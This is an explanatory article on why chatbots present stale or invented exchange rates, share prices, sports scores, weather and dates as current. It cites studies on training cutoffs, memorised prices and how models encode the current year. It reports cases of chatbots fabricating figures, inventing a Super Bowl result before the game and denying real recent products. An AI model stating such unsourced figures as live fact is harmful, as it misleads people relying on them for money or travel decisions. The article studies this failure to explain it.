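# Chatbots that present outdated or invented figures as live information

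## What happens when a chatbot without live data is asked for something current?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by calculating what is likely to come next. Many of the questions people ask it are live questions, whose right answers depend on when they are asked, such as what a euro is worth in dollars, whether it is raining in Lyon or who won last night's game. The model was trained on text that stops at some date, so unless something supplies fresher information, it can only draw on that older text to answer. Chatbots still often give a definite figure, worded as though it were current.

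### Why a model's knowledge stops

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text while a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The model learns most of its facts in this stage, and it learns a fact that appears on thousands of pages much better than one that appears on two. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-made) data. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions, keeps to a certain tone and declines certain requests. This stage shapes the model's behaviour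 far more than it adds facts.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed. Everyone who uses a given version gets the same weights, on release day and a year later, and nothing a user types alters them. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. This boundary is seldom sharp, which is one reason to treat a stated cutoff with some caution. Developers could in principle train continuously, but that would be too expensive. Hart (2026) explains in *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* that a training run takes weeks or months of heavy computing, so companies train in batches and release each result as a new version.

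Anything newer than the cutoff has to reach the model as text during the conversation. The developer can put it in the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation and often includes today's date. The user can type or paste it, or a tool such as a web search or price feed can fetch it. Some products also save notes about a user between chats, which return as text and don't change the model's weights. A chatbot can have any of these and still lack the live data a question needs. For example, a system prompt that gives the date as 5 December 2026 doesn't provide that day's exchange rate.

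### Five replies to one question

In a hypothetical example with invented rates, the euro is worth 1.10 dollars when a model's training data ends in May and 1.16 dollars when someone asks in December, "What is the euro-dollar rate right now?"

A chatbot asked for the current euro-dollar exchange rate might reply that one euro is worth 1.10 dollars. This is a stale answer, a value that was once true but is presented as current. It might instead give an invented figure, replying that the euro closed at 1.1385 today, up 0.4 percent, when no market ever recorded that close. It might reply that the rate was about 1.10 at the end of May 2026 and will have moved since, which gives the reader an as-of date, the date when the value was true. It might say only that it cannot see current exchange rates. If it does have a tool for looking up the rate, it might return 1.16 with the time and the name of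 the service that published it.

Stale answers and invented figures mislead in different ways. A stale answer gives a real value without its date, so adding a date such as "at the end of May" would make it true. That would not fix an invented figure. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, but it can be hard to see from the outside, particularly with currencies. Since 1999 the euro has traded at most values between roughly 0.83 and 1.60 dollars, so a plausible invented rate will usually match the rate on some past day. The difference is clearer with football scores, because a match has only one final score.

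A stale figure and an invented one can both look exactly like a looked-up one, because all three are given as a number in the present tense. The invented close looks the most careful, with its four decimals and daily change, because market reports have that form and a model can reproduce it without the report. Someone about to change 5,000 euros who relied on the stale answer would expect 5,500 dollars instead of 5,800, and nothing in the wording would warn them.

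Neither the dated value nor the plain "I cannot see that" misleads. Both count as abstention in the broad sense, which covers declining to give a definite answer and also giving one with its limits stated. The dated value can be more useful, since somebody who only wants to know whether a euro buys more or less than a dollar can learn that from the May figure but not from a bare refusal. It also carries more risk, because it is honest only if the as-of date is right and the value really held on that date. The looked-up value is the only one of the five that answers the question asked, provided that the tool found the right page and the page was up to date.

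### Wrong dates and denied events

Two other faults come from the same gap, and neither needs a price or a score to appear.

One possible error is misstating today's date. A language model has no clock, so if neither the system prompt nor a tool provides the date, the model can only produce one that fits the patterns in its training text, which may be well before the actual date. The error carries over into anything the model calculates from that date, such as a person's age, the days left before a deadline, or whether a passport has expired. It also makes old figures seem current, so a warning seems unnecessary. If a reply assumes it is still May 2026, for example, an exchange rate from that month will seem to need no as-of date.

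The other error is denying a recent event because it is missing from the training data. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. A model whose training data ended that spring or summer has no record of the release. If a user asks it about Gemini 4 Argon with search switched off, it may reply that no such product exists and that the name must be a mistake. The weights contain no trace of either an event after the cutoff or one that never happened, so the model can't distinguish the two from its weights alone. The accurate reply would be that the training data contains no record of the product, which may be newer than the data. Accepting whatever the user asserts would not solve the problem, because people also ask about products and deaths that are only rumours.

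A chatbot can make several of these errors in one conversation. If a user asks who is leading a tournament now under way, the chatbot may assume it is still the previous year, deny that the tournament has begun, and then invent a league table when the user insists.

### Some facts age faster than others

The harm an old value does depends on how fast the fact changes. The training cutoff hardly matters for fixed facts, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell. Tax thresholds, the newest phone in a product line and the head of a government change about once a year or once every few years. The weather, the headlines and league standings change daily. Share prices, exchange rates and the score of a match in progress change by the minute, so a value recalled from training is right only by luck.

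This kind of division goes back at least to FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions that Tu Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test how well language models handle changing facts. FreshQA separates questions by whether their answers almost never change, change over several years, or change within a year or less, and it has a fourth group for questions with a false premise. The fastest-changing group covers both an annual tax threshold and a share price. A finer division is useful for live questions, because six months after a model's training cutoff the tax threshold may well still be right, while the share price is almost certainly wrong.

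If a fact changes at random moments, on average once every *T* years, the chance that a value recorded *t* years ago still holds is e^(−*t*/*T*). Half a year after the cutoff, the recorded value of a fact that changes every four years on average has about an 88 percent chance of still being correct. The chance is about 61 percent for a fact that changes yearly and almost zero for one that changes daily. The formula is only a rough guide, because real changes often follow a calendar. Tax thresholds, for example, tend to move on a set day.

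Facts that change slowly probably deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Most people would hesitate to trade on a share price from a chatbot's memory. But a chatbot is right about tax thresholds often enough that people rarely check them, and when a threshold has changed, the chatbot gives the old figure in the same words it used when that figure was correct.

### How old the built-in knowledge is in late 2026

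Developers publish training cutoffs, usually in their documentation for programmers. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, comes second-hand from *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Age in early December 2026 | Source |
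|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | about 5 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | about 6½ months | TrustList |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | about 7 months | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, in some domains January 2025 | about 8 months, in some domains about 22 | Google DeepMind |

So a leading assistant that answers from its weights alone has information from last summer at best. Even a new release can be out of date, since by these dates GPT-6.2 Astra was already six months behind when it came out.

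Google's unusual qualification about domains appears in the same wording in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which does not name the domains, so a user cannot tell whether the newer or older date applies to a given question. For a long time, the only date was January 2025. Google's *Gemini models* lists it for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose knowledge was about ten months old when it launched in November 2025. 9to5Google reported that the cutoff moved to March 2026 only with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. Where the older date still applies, a fact that changes yearly has about a one-in-six chance of still being right, according to the rough formula.

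Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. Its page *Claude Fable 5.1* distinguishes the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates fall in June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives February 2025 as the reliable date, while the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data five months later, in July 2025. Both dates are correct, so a person who asks how current Haiku 4.5 is can find two official answers. The model's weights may contain some information about events between those dates, but not much.

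Some developers give no cutoff date. *How stale is your AI?*, Jozefiak's September 2026 tally of 20 current models from eight developers, found that only ten had a cutoff published by the developer. Jozefiak could not establish a date for three models from the French company Mistral AI.

The age in the table is also a minimum, because models stay in service long after their release and businesses that build chatbots on them do not always switch to the newest. Anthropic lists 1 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.1. By then its knowledge will be about fourteen months old. Customers often have no way to see which model a shop's or bank's chatbot uses.

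## Where do the made-up prices, scores and temperatures come from?

A chatbot without live data writes today's price the same way it writes the rest of the sentence, without looking it up. The result may be a real price from its training data, a mixture of several real prices, or just a number formatted like a price.

### How a number gets into the sentence

The pieces of text that a language model produces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. From the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, with likelier tokens coming up more often, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps, where each *x* is a token and the bar means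 "given":

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for Amazon's share price and it has written "The current price is $". A digit nearly always follows such words in the training data, so digits get almost all the probability. To avoid giving a number, the chatbot would have had to write something else earlier, such as "I can't see live prices", and how often it does that depends largely on post-training. The word "current" does little to narrow down the number, because it precedes many prices in the training data, each current on the day someone wrote the page, often with no date in the same sentence.

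If many pages in the training data put Amazon's share price at about $3,400, "3" may be the most likely first digit, and the digits that followed it on those pages then become likely too. In that case, the model has recalled a real but outdated price.

A model can blend similar prices from its training data into a new one. Suppose a share closed at $152 on one day and $168 on another, and the model writes one digit at a time. Both prices start with 1, and the model might write 5 next. If it has learned only a weak link between the second and third digits, it may then write 8, producing $158, which wasn't the price on either day.

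When the training data barely covers a company, the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the possible digits of its share price. The format is still predictable, with a dollar sign, two or three digits, a decimal point and two more digits. The sampling program fills in that format by picking among almost equally likely digits, which produces an invented figure.

Removing the randomness from how a chatbot picks tokens helps very little. Developers can do this by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the sampling program favour the most likely token every time. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on quarterly growth figures for the US economy. The estimates at zero and at the usual setting were nearly the same, and both had a correlation of 0.79 with the true figures. A user who asks twice and gets the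 same price therefore has little reason to trust it more.

### What models recall, and what they blend

Chatbots can recall past figures accurately. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on every trading day since 1990. Its answers were off by an average of 0.61 percent for the 8,488 days before the cutoff and 16.87 percent for the days from October 2023 to February 2025. GPT-4o gave a figure for 292 of those 354 later days.

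Nearly all of the later errors were underestimates. The index rose by almost 40 percent over those 17 months, so estimates that stayed near the last level in the training data fell further behind.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also ran the test with the previous two days' index levels in the prompt. The error for days after the cutoff shrank to 0.64 percent, about as small as for days the model had learned about. But the answers got the direction of the day's move right only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The model was staying close to the levels in the prompt, which can produce a small error without any information about the day itself.

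Newer models show the same drop in accuracy after their training cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models four candidate values for each of many dated financial facts, and scored only the facts for which repeating the previous month's value would be wrong. GPT-5, released in 2025, picked the right month-end share price 59 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. When the prompt told it to answer as of the month before, its accuracy across all the facts was 83 percent for dates before its cutoff and 39 percent for dates after it. *MemTrial* (2026), which tested how well models recall the returns on whole classes of investment, found that every model reproduced outcomes from before its cutoff and hardly any from after it.

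The best evidence for blending comes from Crane and colleagues. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's economic growth and revises it later, so the training data contains more than one figure for the same quarter. When the researchers asked Claude for the revised figure, its answers best matched a mixture of 59 percent revised figure and 41 percent first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the best match was 66 percent first estimate and 34 percent revised figure. But each data point was an average of ten replies, so some of the apparent blending may come from averaging replies that gave the first estimate with replies that gave the revised figure.

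They also looked for blending across dates, by checking whether surprises in one quarter's growth affected the answer for the quarter before. They found no effect in a simple comparison, but did find one after accounting for growth in the surrounding quarters. They call this evidence preliminary.

Besides blending, stock splits may also cause confusion about older prices. *ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can disregard later events, compared the Apple share prices one model recalled with the real prices. The model's answers jumped about for dates before mid-2020 and followed the true price closely from 2021. Apple split each of its shares into four at the end of August 2020, so for earlier dates the web has both the original price and a restated one a quarter as large. This could well account for some of the jumping.

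Models can also be less reliable about the last months before their cutoff. In tests by Crane and colleagues, Claude's errors for most of the economic series roughly doubled over the year leading up to its cutoff. They suggest that less text is available about those months, because press reports appear at once but books and academic papers come months or years later. The most recent prices in a model's training data are therefore likely to appear in the least text, and the model may instead give an older price that appears more often.

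When Crane and colleagues asked for values up to 2027, Claude supplied figures past its training cutoff, along a smooth line from the last period it had learned about. However, the prompt insisted on a single number, because earlier versions had produced many ranges and refusals, and the replies described these values as forecasts. Such forecasts can be poor. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's predictions of US inflation in real time and found them "largely inaccurate and stale".

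### Ten share prices in November 2026

In a small test reported in *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large American companies and compared its answers with live quotes. Without data, the model had to recall or invent the prices. They were off by 210 percent on average, and none came within 5 percent of the live price. When the researchers put the live quotes into the prompt, the model reproduced all ten exactly. Mistral-7B is a small model first released in 2023, with about seven billion weights, and the leading assistants of late 2026 are far more capable.

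They published six of the ten answers given without data. The last two columns below convert the Alphabet and Amazon answers into today's shares.

| Company | Live price | Mistral-7B's answer | Error | Answer in today's shares | Error after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $217.95 | $163.00 | 25% | – | – |
| AMD | $559.31 | $103.00 | 82% | – | – |
| Apple | $346.96 | $134.70 | 61% | – | – |
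| Tesla | $407.43 | $1.00 | 100% | – | – |
| Alphabet | $322.88 | $1,630.00 | 405% | $81.50 | 75% |
| Amazon | $254.21 | $3,400.00 | 1,237% | $170.00 | 33% |

Rajpurohit and colleagues note that the Alphabet and Amazon answers match prices from before the companies split their shares. Both carried out 20-for-1 splits in 2022, which turned each share into 20 shares worth a twentieth as much. Adjusted for the split, the Amazon answer falls from $3,400 to $170 and its error from 1,237 to 33 percent. The Alphabet answer falls from $1,630 to $81.50 and its error from 405 to 75 percent.

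These two answers contribute (405 + 1,237) / 10, or about 164 of the 210 percentage points in the headline figure. With both converted, the average error over all ten companies falls to about 57 percent. That is still useless to an investor, but it is the kind of error that several years of price changes would produce, whereas 210 percent suggests made-up numbers.

The average also treats high and low answers unequally, because a price that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 percent, while the error on one that is too high has no limit. Tesla's $1.00 was too low by a factor of about 407 and counts as a 100 percent error, but Amazon's $3,400, which was too high by a factor of about 13, counts for twelve times as much.

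The Tesla answer looks invented. Tesla first sold shares to the public in 2010, at $17, and nobody quoted the stock near a dollar at the time. But charts that adjust old prices for Tesla's later stock splits start at just over a dollar, so the model may have partly recalled one of those prices. The answer could also be a scoring error, if the researchers' program took the last number in each reply, as it did in their arithmetic tests.

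Nvidia has the smallest error of the six, but this is probably luck and not a sign that the model had better information about Nvidia than about Amazon. The $163 price fits Nvidia in 2022, before the company split its shares ten for one in June 2024. If the figure dates from then, it equals $16.30 in today's shares, which is 93 percent too low. It looks close only because the value of an old share rose about thirteenfold and the split divided the price by ten. Nvidia also traded around $163 in the summer of 2025, but Mistral-7B is older than that. The number could also be a plausible invention, in which case the small error would still be luck.

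The Alphabet price is older than the model's release date would suggest. Alphabet last traded near $1,630 in autumn 2020, about three years before Mistral-7B came out. A stale answer can be no newer than the model's training cutoff, but it may be much older.

The 0.00 percent result with live quotes is less impressive than it sounds, because the model only had to copy a number from its prompt. It does show that the missing quote caused the errors. Rajpurohit and colleagues conclude that the remedy is a data feed, not a larger model. They didn't test a larger model on the price questions, but their reasoning holds because a price set after training can't be in a model's weights, whatever the model's size. A feed brings its own risks, and in another trial their full system presented sample figures for AMD as Nvidia's.

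### How far an old price drifts

How wrong a perfectly recalled price will be depends on its age and on how much the price tends to move. Economists often treat prices as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the changes before it. Ups and downs then partly cancel, and the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time:

typical move = annual volatility × √(years elapsed)

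Annual volatility is the standard deviation of the change in price over one year. It might be 40 percent for a volatile technology share and 8 percent for a pair of major currencies. After 18 months, the typical move is 0.40 × √1.5, or about 49 percent, for the share, and 0.08 × √1.5, or about 10 percent, for the currency pair. These percentages are logarithmic, so a doubling and a halving count as moves of equal size. About two times out of three, a share that was $100 would now be between $61 and $163, and a euro that bought $1.10 would now buy between $1.00 and $1.21.

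| Age of the recalled price | Typical move, share at 40% | Typical move, currency pair at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 2% |
| 6 months | 28% | 6% |
| 18 months | 49% | 10% |
| 5 years | 89% | 18% |

Stale exchange rates are much harder to spot than stale share prices, so, like old tax thresholds, they will often go unchecked. Someone who follows a company even loosely may notice that its share price is off by half, but few people would notice that a euro rate is off by 6 percent, roughly the gap between the 1.10 and 1.16 dollars in the earlier example. If price changes follow a bell curve, a six-month-old exchange rate has about a 62 percent chance of being within 5 percent of today's rate, compared with about 14 percent for the share.

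The *FinVeriQA* score of none out of ten does not prove that the prices were invented, since stale prices could easily produce it. Suppose a model had recalled ten share prices perfectly, but all of them were 18 months old. By the same arithmetic, each would have about an 8 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the live price. If the ten prices moved independently, there would be about a 43 percent chance that none of them was that close.

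The formula ignores the tendency of share prices to rise over the years, which makes outdated prices too low more often than too high. All six published Mistral-7B answers are too low once the Alphabet and Amazon prices are adjusted for stock splits, and GPT-4o's index levels were also too low. The formula also ignores splits, which can multiply an error overnight without changing the company's value.

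### Figures that few pages record

A model's figure may be out of date, but the model may also never have learned the correct one. In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (2023), Kang and Liu ruled out outdated data as a cause by asking only about dates that the training data covered. They asked for the highest and lowest prices of 70 randomly chosen shares on each of four days in 2022, which made 560 questions.

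The chat version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, gave a price every time. None was exactly right, only 2.7 percent had the right whole-dollar amount, and the average error was about $6,380. Few American shares cost more than $1,000, so some of the answers must have been far too high. Other answers were plausible but wrong. For example, the model gave $149.99 as the highest price of the chemical company Chemours on 23 May 2022, although Chemours had never traded above $60.

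GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave no price in reply to any of the 560 questions. Kang and Liu had chosen dates within Llama 2's training period, so the lack of prices can't be explained by the dates being too recent for every model in the test. OpenAI's models did not keep this habit. GPT-4o later readily stated index levels for days after its cutoff, though the prompts in the two tests differed.

When Kang and Liu put sample questions with real prices into the prompt, the chat model's average error fell from $6,380 to about $235, but the proportion of answers with the right whole-dollar amount rose only from 2.7 to 3.4 percent. The examples indicated how large a share price usually is, but not what any of the other shares had cost. A more plausible guess may do more damage than an absurd one, because a reader is less likely to question it.

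Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, studied the effect of time and company size by asking 197,011 questions about the yearly revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States, covering 1980 to 2022. They counted an answer within 10 percent of the true revenue as correct and any other figure as a hallucination. The hallucinations therefore mix invented figures with outdated ones, since a wrong answer may be the company's real revenue from another year.

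All four models in the full test did better on recent years. For 2017, Llama 3 70B was correct for 54 percent of companies, compared with only 6 percent for 1995. The pattern also held for 430 companies that had been listed throughout the 43 years, so a changing mix of companies does not explain it. Accuracy fell for 2021 and 2022, and Shah and colleagues do not explain why. This may be partly because training data contains less about the period just before a model's cutoff, as Crane and colleagues observed with economic data.

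The models were also more likely to answer correctly about larger companies. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high with Llama 3 70B and 2.5 times as high with GPT-4o. But the odds of a wrong figure were also higher, by about 21 percent for Llama 3 70B and 10 percent for GPT-4o. Wrong figures were likewise more common for recent years, as a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

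A model can fail by giving no figure as well as by giving a wrong one. The models tested often gave no figure for an obscure company in 1985. For a famous company in 2018, they nearly always gave one, and it was right more often, though far from always. A model seems more likely to give a number when the company's name is familiar, whether or not it has learned the right one. The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model among them, already gave fewer wrong figures for very recent years. If the pattern persists in current models, chatbots are least likely to admit they don't know a figure for the companies people ask about most.

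### Matches and weather

Past sports results follow the same pattern as company figures. Shah and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B how many points Spanish football clubs finished with in seasons from 1980 to 2020. It did better on recent seasons and on clubs that finished near the top. The odds of an answer within 5 percent of the true total were about 23 times as high for first-division clubs as for second-division clubs.

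A model has no result to recall for a match that has not taken place, so any score it gives is invented. In the best-known case, from February 2024, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot described the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, as already over before the Kansas City Chiefs and San Francisco 49ers had played it. Copilot had the 49ers winning 24–21, according to Geo News' *Google, Microsoft chatbots generate fictional Super Bowl stats, highlighting GenAI's limitations* (2024). MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of the Super Bowl before the game* reports that Gemini had the Chiefs winning and gave player statistics, including 286 rushing yards for Kansas City's quarterback. That would be an ordinary total for a quarterback's passes but is absurd for running with the ball, so a number typical of passing had ended up under rushing.

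ChatGPT did much the same in a reply that NESN (2024) quoted. It correctly gave the date as 11 February 2024, the day of the game, but still invented a result, stating that the 49ers had won 34–28 the day before. The Chiefs won 25–22 in overtime, as Hypertext reported.

The chatbots could have repeated an old score, because the same two teams had met in the Super Bowl of February 2020, which the Chiefs won 31–20. Neither 24–21 nor 34–28 matches that result. Both are normal football scores, however, and a model can write a realistic match report without a real match to base it on, just as it can write a market report without real prices. The case involves chatbots from early 2024, so it is better evidence of how the error arises than of how often it happens today.

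A chatbot has plenty of past weather to recall, but hardly any of it bears on today's. Without a forecast, the best guess is the average for the season. Suppose that December afternoons in Lyon average 7 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. A chatbot that always answered 7 would typically be off by about 4 degrees. A chatbot that samples its answer tends to give one plausible December temperature instead, perhaps 3 or 11. Its error then combines the spread of the real weather with the spread of its guesses, which gives √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 degrees. Rain is similar. If it rains on one day in three, always answering "dry" is right 67 percent of the time, while answering "rain" at random on a third of days is right only 56 percent of the time.

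A temperature guessed from the December average, unlike a guessed share price, hardly gets less accurate as the model ages, because that average changes very little from year to year. The guess also seldom looks wrong. Someone in Lyon can check it by looking out of the window, but someone in another country packing for a trip there sees only a believable temperature for the time of year.

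## Why does a model hold a wrong idea of the current year?

Even a rough guess at the temperature in Lyon depends on the month. If the prompt doesn't include a date, a model can only infer the year from training text written in many different years.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured the year that models treat as the present in two ways, through grammar and by asking directly. In the finished assistants they examined most closely, both methods gave a year close to the training cutoff. But the two years come from different stages of training, and changing one usually leaves the other almost unchanged.

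### Two ways to measure it

The associative current year is the year implied by verb tense. The researchers give a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and record the probabilities it assigns to the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. They repeat this for every year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The associative year is the first year *y* for which

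*P*(is, are or will | "In *y* there") > *P*(was or were | "In *y* there")

Suppose a model gives past verb forms a probability of 70 percent for 2021, 55 percent for 2022 and 40 percent for 2023, and gives present and future forms a combined 25, 40 and 55 percent for the same years. Its associative year is 2023, when the present and future forms first become more likely than the past forms. The present and future count together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

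The declarative current year is the year a model states when asked. The researchers gave each assistant ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave it openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is". They took the most likely reply to each prompt, averaged the ten years and rounded the result. If nine replies gave 2023 and one gave 2013, the declarative year would be 2022, even though the model never stated that year.

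### Verb tense follows the pre-training data

Across 13 base models whose training data ended between 2020 and 2023, the associative year differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. An older method, which looks for the monthly version of Wikipedia text that a model predicts best, was off by an average of 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the opening reduced the associative method's average error to nine months. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, which switched tense five years too late. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average.

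Models that get the year wrong usually place it too early. Four models switched from the past tense to the present and future tenses in the year of their training cutoff, eight switched one or two years too early, and only one switched too late. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with training data up to December 2023, already favoured the present and future tenses for 2022.

Simple counting would produce such a lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the web has 60 sentences about each year in the present or future tense, all written in that year or earlier, and that every later year adds 40 in the past tense. If the training data ends in December 2023, 2021 has 60 present or future sentences and 80 past ones, while 2022 has 60 and 40. The first year with fewer past sentences than present or future ones is therefore 2022, although the data runs to the end of 2023.

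Van Adrichem and colleagues could compare such counts with real models because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data of its OLMo 2 models. These models were pre-trained in two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, better selected mix. The researchers counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples from both stages. Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, while looser counts of years and verbs in the same sentence implied 2017 and 2023. The models' associative years also rose between the stages, from 2021 to 2023 for OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7B version. The associative year hardly changed within each stage, and it persisted through post-training.

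The two stages differed in more than their dates, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the dates caused the change. Liu (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Lüshi-1840*, training small models on classical Chinese texts with different end dates. Liu measured how well each model predicted a later history of China, relative to a modern model. The model whose texts ended around 1840 had 1.33 times as much relative difficulty with events after 1840 as with events up to 1820. Adding later court records to the training data cut that ratio to 1.16.

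Liu also found no sharp change at the intended cutoff. The main model's difficulty began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that made up most of the late material stopped at 1820. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on period in English. Its model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, assigned increasingly low probabilities to later events, while Llama 3.1 8B showed little change across the centuries. Neither project measured verb tense, but both support the view that a model's sense of period comes from its training texts, including how thinly they cover the final years.

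### The stated year comes from post-training

Base models assign a low probability to any one year as the current year, and their most likely year varies with the prompt. At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 1B had a declarative year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. On average, it gave its most likely year a probability of 6.1 percent. The 7B model averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years, and gave its most likely year an average probability of 5.7 percent.

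This changed in supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, which uses example conversations. Afterwards both models answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with probabilities of 60 percent for the 1B model and 52.5 percent for the 7B model, about ten times as high as before. The later steps of post-training made little difference. The year 2023 was the cutoff year and the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples.

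Fine-tuning might have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions consistently, or because the examples are full of a particular year. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues deleted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 for nine of the ten prompts and no year for the other. A comparison model trained on the full data gave 2023. Learning to answer was therefore enough to make the replies agree, but not to produce the usual year. Including the years also raised the probability of the model's answer from 19 percent to 47.5 percent.

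They then kept all the examples and trained eight models, shifting every year in each model's training data by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven models output the shifted year exactly, and the eighth was one year off. The model trained with 200 added to every year gave the current year as 2223.

Fine-tuning examples are expensive to produce, so a developer might reuse old ones and accidentally cause a smaller version of this error. If most of the dated examples come from 2024, a model whose pre-training data runs to 2026 might still state that it is 2024. Luo and colleagues guarded against the opposite problem with their 1913 model. Ordinary fine-tuning examples would have reintroduced modern language, so the researchers allowed only replies built from the vocabulary of the old documents.

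### What the researchers found inside the network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer calculates a long list of numbers for every token, which becomes the input to the next layer. Researchers can overwrite some of these numbers partway through and see how this affects the output.

Van Adrichem and colleagues searched OLMo 2 7B's internal lists of numbers for a single direction that controls whether the model chooses past or future tense. A direction here is one weighted combination of those numbers. They ran the model on one year, say 2050, and copied the value along that direction into a run on another year, say 1950. If the direction carries the relevant information, the model should now continue "In 1950, there" with "will" or "is". They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32.

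The control tests make this more convincing. Copying along a random direction had no systematic effect, and copying from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed. Copying from a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked over 90 percent of the time in several early layers but not in later ones. The early layers apparently represent 1945 as a possible year whatever its role in the sentence.

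In a second test, the researchers set the output of small groups of layers to zero, one token at a time. The choice of tense depended mostly on early layers at the year and late layers at the final word. Other researchers have found much the same pattern when models recall facts. In effect, the model recalls whether 1960 is past the same way it recalls that Paris is the capital of France.

The researchers found no such route for the declarative year. When they repeated the zeroing test with four prompts, "What is the current year?", "What is the date today?", "Current year:" and "Date today:", the layers and tokens that mattered varied with the wording. The first token of the prompt often had the largest effect even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to focus much of their processing on the first token, whatever it is.

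This evidence is weaker than the result for tense. The researchers ran the copying test only on tense, so the declarative year may have a similar direction that they didn't look for. They also tested only one model, and zeroing whole groups of layers is a crude way to find a mechanism that might be spread thinly across the network.

### Moving one year without the other

The usual remedy for a wrong year is to put the right one in the system prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) note in *The Date You Didn't Set* that many open models come with software that does this automatically. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the prompt "The current year is [target year]" with every year from 1900 to 2250.

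A version of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned with a dated system prompt gave the target year in 94.6 percent of cases, compared with 50.7 percent for the same model without that preparation. The associative year matched in only 1.7 percent of cases with the preparation and 1.4 percent without it. When told that it was 1988, the prepared model gave 1988 as the year but still used the past tense for years up to 2021.

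The researchers repeated the test on larger and newer models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models Google released in 2025, and Qwen3.5 is a 2026 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The size in each model's name is its approximate number of weights in billions.

| Model | Declarative year matches the prompt | Associative year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
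| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

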